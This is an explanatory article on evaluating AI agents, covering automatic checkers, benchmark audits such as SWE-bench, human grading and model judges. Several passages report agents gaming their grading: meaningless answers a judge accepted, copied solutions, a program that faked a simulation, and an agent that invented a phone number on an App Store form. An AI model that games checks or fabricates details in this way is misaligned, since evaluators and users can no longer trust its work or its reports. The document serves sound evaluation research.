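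On one question about a Formula 1 race, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure but gave the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84 because it added up the drivers' points itself instead of using the required code tool. On 15 older questions, o3-mini scored much lower on procedure than GPT-4.1-mini (44.3 against 70.2) but got six answers right, while GPT-4.1-mini got five. The study is tiny and its models are old, but it shows why procedure and correctness are worth scoring separately. Averaging the two scores would hide whether an agent had made an error or taken a shortcut.

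### Gaia2's checker, step by step

Gaia2, the phone-assistant test, checks the agent's actions with a program that Meta calls the ARE Verifier. Annotators wrote a reference solution for each scenario, consisting of the smallest set of state-changing actions that completes it, with arrows showing which actions depend on which. If the user asks the agent to book a cab, then email Priya the pickup time and add the ride to the calendar, the reference solution has three actions, with arrows from the booking to the email and to the calendar entry.

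1. It separates reads from writes. Searching the inbox or looking up a contact changes nothing, so the agent may do it as often as it likes.
2. It counts how often the agent used each writing tool. The counts must equal those in the reference solution, so a second calendar entry fails the run at once.
3. It sorts the reference actions so that each comes after the actions it depends on.
4. For each reference action, it looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and has no match yet. It compares rigid fields exactly, such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering. For free text, a language model reads the user's task and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent, following written guidelines for that tool.
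5. It checks causal order. Every action that this one depends on must already have a match earlier in the run. The agent can send the email before or after adding the calendar entry, but must book the cab before doing either.
6. It checks timing if the reference solution specifies a delay. The delay runs from the agent's own earlier action, so an agent that emails Priya a minute late also gets an extra minute before a follow-up is due.
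7. It passes the run only if every reference action has a match.

The model in step 4 answers only narrow questions about pieces of text, so a good explanation from the agent can't make up for a missing cab. But the checker ignores what the agent read, so an agent that looked through the user's private messages for no reason would still pass.

The matching also requires each scenario to have only one correct set of writes. Meta designed the scenarios this way, and an agent fails if it sends a message through the wrong one of two messaging apps. Running the corner shop for a month has no single correct set of writes.

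### The test on 450 trajectories

Froger and colleagues first tested the checker by altering reference solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. They then compared its verdicts with hand labels on 450 trajectories from agents built on various models. As a baseline, they gave Llama 3.3 70B all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt and asked it for a verdict.

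| Grader | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, with Llama 3.3 70B for free text | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Checker, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for free text | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Checker, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 for free text | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs succeeded. Llama alone must have passed roughly 100 failed runs, while the checker using Llama passed one or two. The improvement therefore came from dividing the work into small comparisons and using code for the counting, ordering and timing.

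The labels in this comparison record the "expected verifier outcome", which seems to mean whether a run should pass under the checker's rules rather than whether the user would have been satisfied. If an annotator overlooked a second good solution when writing the reference, a run that used it would presumably be labeled a failure, and the checker's rejection of it would count as correct. The high precision and recall therefore show that the checker applies its rules correctly, but they are little evidence of whether the reference solutions are complete.

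The baseline is also weak. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and Froger and colleagues tried newer models inside the checker but not alone. They had tuned the checker's prompts for Llama, which may be why Llama did slightly better in the checker than the newer models. Finally, the 450 runs came from agents trying to solve the tasks, whereas an agent they trained with an early version of the checker learned to write meaningless answers that the model in step 4 accepted. They fixed this by adding a check on the style of messages.

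### A valid task and a valid grader

Zhu and colleagues distinguish faults in an agent test's tasks from faults in its grader. A test has *task validity* when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* when the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has succeeded. A flight-booking test lacks task validity if no flights are available because the website is down, even if the grader works perfectly. It lacks outcome validity if the grader accepts a booking for the wrong day.

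Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these two conditions into specific questions, such as whether leftover data from one run could affect the next and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. A third part covers reporting. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with flawed tasks, seven with flawed grading, and none that met every reporting criterion. Later papers have begun to assess their own benchmarks against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, lists the lack of a human baseline as its benchmark's main gap.

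Their best-known finding is that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The checker passes these runs if the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes them all.

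This makes other scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% might have passed all the impossible tasks, which are 38% of the total, just by failing to change anything. The other 12 points would then come from the 62% of tasks that required a change, so it would have solved only 19% of those. The checker could instead require evidence of a proper refusal, such as the agent looking up the ticket and telling the customer why it couldn't change it.

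The problem persists in τ²-bench, the original benchmark's successor. *Veritas* (2026) ran trial solutions through the official checkers of 146 τ²-bench tasks. In 24 tasks, an empty run passed the database comparison, though it might still fail the benchmark's separate check of expected actions. In another 33, the checker rejected the empty run but accepted a solution that was only nearly right. Checkers for other kinds of work did better. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks, 6 of the 66 checkers accepted a corrupted result.

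Sometimes the checker looks for a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. For one type of attack, its checker looked for a particular command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without having run. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated scores by 32.5%.

Checkers also reject valid solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed a sample of failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken. The rate varied with the method of checking. In OSWorld, which checks the state of a desktop computer, 14.0% of the sampled failures were valid solutions that the checker rejected. In WorkArena, which checks database records, none of the 24 sampled verdicts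 was wrong, but with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. The audit covered only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often these checkers pass runs that should fail.

Evaluators easily mistake such faults for weaknesses of the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents revive abandoned software. While building it, the researchers found 28 faults in their own checkers, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

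### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 made it into the new set. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second review, covering 138 of the 500 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

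The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't contain that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else crashes the test. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked extra features that the task didn't mention. One description reports a single bug, but the original developers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

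OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and this is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining 19.1 points.

A further reason for doubt is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter with a specific name, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the name from the project's release notes. Overly strict tests therefore favour models that were trained on the original fix.

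OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

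This estimate makes the high scores on SWE-bench Pro hard to explain. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes probably came from tests that were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the investigator agents did so in only 4.1%. Other passes may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

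OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in attributing low scores to flaws in the benchmarks. The examples it published for SWE-bench Verified are easy to check, but its overall percentages depend on its own reviewers. *TestJack* (2026) looks for the opposite error, faulty code that passes. Its auditing agent examines passing code and writes new tests to expose faults, and a second agent decides which of these tests are fair given the original instruction.

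Even the number of tasks behind a score can vary. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because their tests don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used only 477 to evaluate GPT-5.

### Four runs to try before launch

Evaluators could catch many of these faults by testing the checker on a few prepared runs before testing any agent. The table shows four such runs for the milk order.

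| Prepared run | Example | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Orders 40 litres for Thursday and tells Sam | Pass | The task is impossible or the checker has a bug |
| Empty run | Does nothing | Fail | The checker tests only for the absence of damage |
| Different valid solution | Orders 20 litres from each of two suppliers and tells Sam | Pass | The checker accepts only its author's method |
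| Superficially right but wrong | Orders 40 litres for Saturday and tells Sam it will come on Friday | Fail | The checker doesn't compare the email with the order |

The *reference solution* should come from someone following the instructions the agent will get. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* solved each numerical task by the method its specification prescribed and recorded the resulting error. That error shows whether the checker requires more accuracy than the method can deliver. Evaluators should also rerun the reference solution later, because a working task can break. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld had stopped working after the websites changed, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.

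The *empty run* is the easiest to prepare, and it would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. A *different valid solution* is harder to come up with, since task writers tend to think of only one. Evaluators can find some by having several different agents try the task and then reading the runs that were marked as failures. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with easy tasks that agents keep failing, which may be impossible, and hard tasks that they pass, which may have shortcuts.

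The *superficially right but wrong* run takes the most thought. In the software-revival test, one task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. The specification included formulas for the exact solutions to some simple cases. One agent's 134-line program evaluated those formulas without simulating anything, and always reported zero error for one required diagnostic. It passed every check after the researchers renamed one output field. Evaluators can produce many wrong solutions of this kind by changing one detail of the reference solution at a time, such as the date, quantity or recipient.

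A score in dollars has no pass mark, but the same runs can show whether it ranks agents sensibly. After a month in the corner shop, an empty run should have the starting cash minus rent, and a simple program that restocks whatever sells should finish higher. An agent that spends all its cash on crisps it can never sell should finish near the bottom. If the score values stock at its purchase price, as in the vending-machine tests, that agent would tie with the empty run.

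## Grading by people

A program can check that the corner shop ordered 40 litres of milk, but it can't tell whether the agent's plan for the Christmas season is any good. People can judge the plan, and they also recognise good solutions nobody anticipated and notice faults no rule covers. But they are slow and expensive, and two experts often give the same work different verdicts.

Human grading has four main designs, shown here for the Christmas plan. Evaluators often combine them.

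| Design | What the judge sees | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | The agent's plan and a professional's, without names | Which plan is better |
| Scoring by rubric | The plan and a written list of criteria | Which criteria the plan meets |
| Acceptance by the user | The plan, as the shop's owner would receive it | Whether to use it |
| Close reading | The plan and the whole trajectory | How the agent produced it, and whether it did anything wrong on the way |

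### Blind comparison with a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a collection of professional tasks. People from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them.

For each public task, a professional from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work. Each model attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. Graders didn't have to agree, because every comparison counted toward the model's win rate. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model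 at the time, as good as or better than the professional's.

The comparison was only partly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader with a view about AI could have let these clues influence their grades.

To measure how far the experts agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

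A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

If two graders prefer the model's work and a third prefers the professional's, the pair that agrees scores 1 and the other two pairs score 0. Agreement on that piece of work is therefore 33%. Average agreement across all the work was 70.8%.

For comparison, two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always loses. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so two graders who picked it at random at that rate would agree 0.125² + 0.875² = 78% of the time, ignoring ties. For GPT-5, which won 39%, the figure is 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models. They attribute this to how easily graders can tell weak work from a professional's, but chance would also produce part of this pattern.

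Other experts later re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison. In 23% of their ratings, they considered it better than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Adding the 23% to GPT-5's wins would be a mistake, because the experts reviewed only its losses. Reviewing its wins would presumably have reversed some of those too.

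### The same tasks without the experts

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to make these comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other, and it did worse when grading the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the model to grade, for example because it had no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

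GDPval-AA, the model-graded version of GDPval behind most published scores, differs from the original in more than its judge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each agent attempts the 220 tasks once, and a panel of judges compares the results in pairs. The agents use a web browser and a command line in a shared harness, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Scores are Elo ratings, a chess measure that depends on which opponents a player beats. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

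The original GDPval score estimates how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. The GDPval-AA Elo rating estimates how often a model's work beats that of other models, so a model could lead the ranking even if professionals did better on every task.

Evaluators can use a model as the judge and still use human work as the baseline. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared each agent's work with an expert's. It agreed with human graders on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. This looks as good as the agreement between experts, but with so few comparisons the true rate could be between about 55% and 84%.

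### Errors and real disagreements

The experts agreed 71% of the time, but the remaining disagreements aren't necessarily errors, because some criteria permit more than one answer. If two graders disagree about whether the Christmas plan stays within a budget of $2,000, one of them has made an error, and adding up the costs will show which. But two graders who have both read the plan carefully may still disagree about whether it will appeal to local families, because they have different views of what families like.

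Graders can agree almost completely when every criterion has one answer. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, three people scored the agents' work against rubrics of factual checks, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance. They agreed 99.8% of the time by the formula used for GDPval. MKA and GDPval used different tasks and raters, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap in agreement probably comes from what the graders had to decide. By contrast, when blind reviewers in *BenGER* (2026) graded solutions to German legal problems, the highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average.

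Evaluators can separate errors from real disagreements by showing each grader the other's reasons. If a grader changes the verdict after learning of a fact they had overlooked, the disagreement came from an error. If both know the same facts and keep their verdicts, the evaluators need to re-examine the criterion.

Adding graders reduces the effect of individual errors but doesn't resolve real disagreement. If each grader is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 94% of the time. But suppose 60% of all qualified experts would prefer the agent's plan and 40% the professional's. A majority of 25 randomly chosen experts would choose the agent's plan about 85% of the time. The larger panel makes the verdict more predictable, but reporting only that the agent won would hide the 60–40 split among experts.

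Rewriting a vague criterion as several factual ones also has a drawback. GDPval's experts considered style, structure and relevance as well as correctness, and a list of values to check would leave out most of that. An evaluator can instead keep the broad question and report how the graders' judgments were split, or let the person who would use the work decide, since that person's taste is what matters.

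### Would the maintainer accept it?

In open-source software, a contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project or ask for improvements. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automatic tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged unchanged, although four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job properly. The staff estimated that repairing these four would take 26 minutes on average, and at least 15 minutes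 each. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task. The evidence is thin because only four passing solutions were reviewed and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI exposed. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, covering 95 problems, without being told who or what had written each one. Only one maintainer reviewed each pull request, so METR couldn't compare different maintainers' verdicts on the same one.

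METR measured the maintainers' strictness by mixing in 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, of which the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the pass rates on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written.

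The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 solutions, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score for the model in the example might be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error margins. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good work by a model as good work by a person.

Maintainers rejected a third of the human solutions that their own projects had accepted. They worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and different maintainers care about different details. On average, they rated the human solutions 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections probably concerned small faults that an author could fix after a review. The agents had no chance to respond to a review, so METR claims only that passing the tests overstates how much acceptable work they delivered,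 not that they were incapable of it.

### Researchers who grade their own question

For research, the closest equivalent to a maintainer is a scientist who has worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results as conference reviewers. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the questions.

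Ordinary reviewers are less dependable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the same submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure is higher because both committees rejected most papers. If each accepts 25% of the papers and they disagree on 25%, each has accepted 12.5% that the other rejected, which is half of the papers it accepted.

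The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use and six days each. One studied the personas that language models adopt, and the other tried to build a detector for changes in tabular data. They did all the engineering themselves, including repairing computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting complete papers. People stepped in three times, to repair the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

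The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The second agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The trajectories show that the persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, both agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

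These judges were experts but not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Two rejections are weak evidence about a success rate, because an agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The reviewers' reasons are stronger evidence, because they describe papers far below the standard. Kirgis and colleagues found similar faults when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness.

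The research team agreed that the agents had failed but disagreed about why. From the same records, some members saw a lack of creativity, some saw poor judgment, and others thought the agents had become locked into their first idea. The lead researchers also disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Another team might have chosen different questions or explained the failures differently.

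### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent a single task, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy to test whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review that publishing requires. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a virtual Mac, an email account and a developer account. Setup took about eight hours of people's time, $50 and two dry runs that stopped before submission. The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

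In about 45 minutes, the agent built an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable, either because Apple requires a person for certain steps, such as approving the release, or because the harness crashed. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details it had received earlier, then found a stored key and carried on.

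The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

Apple's form also required a phone number. The agent had asked for help with the login, but it made up a phone number from those reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers checked on the agent every day but discovered the invented number only when they later read the logs. They suspect that their warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged the agent to make it up.

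Apple also accepted a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The run was a complete success if judged only by whether Apple accepted the app. A person reviewing the app would have found defects, but would have had to read the trajectory to find the fabrication.

### What a careful reader can miss

Readers of trajectories miss things too, mainly because there is so much to read. Kapoor and colleagues note that the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. So people read samples or use software to search for suspicious passages. Someone who reads a random tenth of the steps has a 10% chance of seeing a fabrication that occupies a single step. A second reader with an independently chosen tenth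 raises the chance to only 19%.

A statement that nobody found misconduct is hard to interpret unless we know how much people read and how they chose what to read. Planting known faults, as in an audit of simulated users, would show roughly how much readers miss.

Judges who see only the finished work also have limited time. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments rather than verify every line. A GDPval grader who spends an hour or two on work that took seven hours may overlook a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet. Disagreement between graders doesn't always reveal such oversights, because two graders can miss the same figure.

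### The case for a single, closely read run

Kapoor and colleagues argue that reading a few runs closely is enough to learn what agents can do at their best. Estimating an average takes many runs, but one success shows that an agent can do the task, and what is possible today at high cost may soon be common. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for large numbers of apps submitted by agents. People can also help the agent past incidental obstacles, and if a dry run exposes a fault in the set-up, researchers can fix it before the real run. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that correcting a published benchmark, by contrast, can take a few months.

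They concede several objections. Nobody can repeat such a run exactly, because websites change and a later agent may find an account of the experiment online. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the analysis but not reproduce the result. A few runs also aren't enough to rank agents, and one success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails 95% of the time can still succeed on its only attempt.

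Human help raises a different problem, because it can become unclear what the agent achieved by itself. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the crash on the harness, not the agent, and they acknowledge that this was a judgment call. They make six recommendations for future evaluations of this kind:

1. State which ability the evaluation measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
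3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Have a second agent monitor the run and flag anything unusual as it happens.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost next to the result.

A monitor might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple. Publishing the logs can conflict with keeping a task secret. One of the two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was still unpublished when their results came out, so they withheld that agent's paper and its detailed logs. Secrecy kept the agent from looking up the answer, but it means outsiders can't check the grade.

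## How a model judge is built

Grading one model on GDPval took about 2,000 hours of expert time. That is too much for most evaluators, so they usually have a language model judge the runs. They have to decide what the judge reads, what kind of verdict it returns, which criteria it applies, and whether it can check anything for itself.

### What the judge sees

In the milk order example, the agent might end its run by reporting that the milk will arrive on Friday. A judge that sees only this *final answer* can't tell whether it is true. A judge that reads the whole *trajectory* may notice that the supplier confirmed delivery for Saturday. *Screenshots* help when the work is visual, such as a poster for the shop window. A judge with access to the *environment* can look up the date in the order book, even if the agent never displayed it.

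Judges that see different evidence can score the same work differently. In *AGENCYBENCH*, agents build software such as board games. Li and colleagues have one model read the code and another look at screenshots and recordings of the product, then average the two scores. In their published example, the agent had to draw a centred board 640 pixels wide. The text judge gave the page 2 out of 10 because the board was 600 pixels wide and off-centre. The vision judge gave it 8 and described the size and position as correct. The average score of 5 does not show that one judge was wrong about the width, which a program could have measured.

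Some judges see only part of the trajectory by design. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had models judge each step of customer-service and coding agents using only what the agent knew at that point, as a monitor would have to do during a run. Data scientists who could see the full trajectories then reviewed the errors the judges flagged. They agreed with the strongest judge on where an error occurred roughly 88% of the time, but on the explanation only 65% of the time, so a developer who relied on the explanations would sometimes fix the wrong thing. The reviewers checked only the flagged steps, so the study can't show how many errors the judges missed.

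### The form of the verdict

A pass or fail is the easiest verdict to test against reference labels, but it gives a near miss the same result as a run that never started. A score can distinguish the two if the judge applies the scale consistently. A preference between two runs doesn't need a scale, but the better run may still be bad.

An output can win a pairwise comparison and still not be good enough. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents turned designs made in Figma, a design program, into working websites. An expert compared the sites in pairs and also rated them from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Only 60% of the winning sites passed.

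The number of points on a scale matters too. In a second set of tasks, agents produced educational videos and presentations, and a model scored each on both a three-point and a five-point scale. The five-point scale halved the number of ties and raised the judge's agreement with experts' preferences from 46.5% to 52.0%. Agreement was still low, although both scales ranked the agents in the same order.

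Besides the run, the judge receives a prompt that may contain a rubric, a reference solution or graded examples. A reference solution is useful when the agent should reproduce something. The websites in *LH-Bench* had to match a design, so the judge compared screenshots of each site with images of the original. For a Christmas sales plan, a reference could, like an answer key, lead the judge to mark down good plans that differ from it. Graded examples can show the judge the difference between a 3 and a 4, but if they are all alike, the judge may mark down good work that doesn't resemble them.

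### Rubric trees

A long task can need hundreds of criteria, and a rubric tree organises them. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each tree divides a replication into parts, then into smaller parts, down to *leaves*, which are criteria specific enough to judge with a yes or no. A leaf may be that the agent wrote the code for a step, that the code ran, or that the result matches the paper's. The researchers developed the trees with the papers' authors. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper.

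Every item has a weight that expresses its importance relative to the others in the same branch. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and the score of any higher item *n* is the weighted average of the items *c* directly below it:

s(n) = Σ_c w_c s(c) / Σ_c w_c.

Applying this formula from the leaves upwards gives the score for the whole run. The table shows a small tree for preparing the corner shop for Christmas, with two runs. A leaf's share of the total is its share of its branch multiplied by the branch's share of the total.

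| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Share of total | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (3) | Stays within $2,000 (1) | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| | Uses last year's sales (1) | 10% | Yes | No |
| | Explains the choice of products (1) | 10% | Yes | No |
| Stock (4) | Compares three suppliers (1) | 10% | Yes | No |
| | Orders sensible quantities (2) | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| | Stock arrives by 20 December (1) | 10% | No | Yes |
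| Communication (3) | Tells Sam the holiday hours (1) | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| | Puts up a notice for customers (1) | 15% | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **55%** |

In run A, the stock branch scores (1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, and the whole run scores (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0.9, even though the Christmas stock arrives on 27 December. The owner would surely prefer run B, where customers can buy mince pies before Christmas, although the agent is careless about almost everything else.

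The delivery date's share of the score is only 10% because of weights that look reasonable one branch at a time, though nobody chose that share. It would fall to 6.7% if the author added two more leaves of weight 1 to the stock branch. Raising the leaf's weight guarantees that runs with the right delivery date score above runs that miss it only if the leaf's share exceeds 50%. Otherwise, a run that gets everything else right can match or outscore one that gets only the date right. It's simpler to give zero to any run that misses the delivery date, as with a run that has an unacceptable side effect.

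To test their judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade several replication attempts leaf by leaf, then compared the model's verdicts with theirs. They reported *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The imaginary judge of 200 shop runs described earlier detected successes with a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 of 0.53. Its F1 for detecting failures is 0.96. *Macro-F1* is the average of the two, here 0.75, so a judge can't get a high score just by being right about the more common verdict.

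OpenAI's o3-mini, grading each leaf separately, reached an F1 of 0.83 on PaperBench for about $66 per attempt. The human graders used the same trees, so this score doesn't measure whether a tree is missing a leaf or has a badly chosen weight. A judge could agree with people on every leaf of the Christmas tree and still rank run A first.

### Who writes the criteria

Having a model write the rubric saves expert time. Gupta and Chandwani compared model-written and expert-written rubrics on 92 runs of the website task. Three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored how well the agents had worked, first against eight criteria written by a model and later against four written by experienced front-end engineers. The table shows the judges' agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

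| Pair of judges | Model-written rubric | Expert-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The engineers wrote criteria that a judge could check against the trajectory. For example, a judge can see whether the agent created a file of the design's colours and spacing before it built any components, which leaves much less to interpretation than "plans well". Agreement was highest, at 0.67, on whether the agent had tested its build, and lowest, at 0.34, on the architecture of its components.

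But the number of criteria also fell from eight to four, so the study can't separate the effect of expert authorship from that of a shorter rubric. And Gupta and Chandwani measured whether the judges agreed with each other, but judges can agree and all be wrong. When they compared the judges with their human expert on individual runs, kappa was 0.06 for the process scores and 0.08 for the scores of the finished websites. The expert judged the websites rather than the process, so the low agreement on the process scores is less surprising than the low agreement on the websites.

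The judges did better at ranking the agents overall. Like the expert, they ranked Google's Gemini CLI below Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They gave Claude Code a slightly higher process score than Codex, while the expert's preferences didn't clearly favor either. These judges might therefore be good enough to spot a clearly weaker agent, but not to decide whether a particular website is acceptable.

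The agents also received the engineers' guidance as instructions, and the rubric checked whether they followed that workflow. The criteria are fair because every agent knew them, but an agent that worked in a different and equally good way would lose points.

A compromise is to have a model draft the criteria and people correct them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of agents that operate desktop computers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided each task into subgoals, and annotators then removed duplicates, added missing subgoals and put the list in order. Correcting a draft is quicker than writing from scratch, but people may overlook a criterion that the model left out.

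### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that works only from its prompt can't recover evidence the prompt lacks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common gaps. The record of the run may omit part of the environment's state, such as a file's final contents, or the verdict may depend on an outside fact, such as the current dosage of a drug. In both cases the judge has to guess or find the missing evidence itself.

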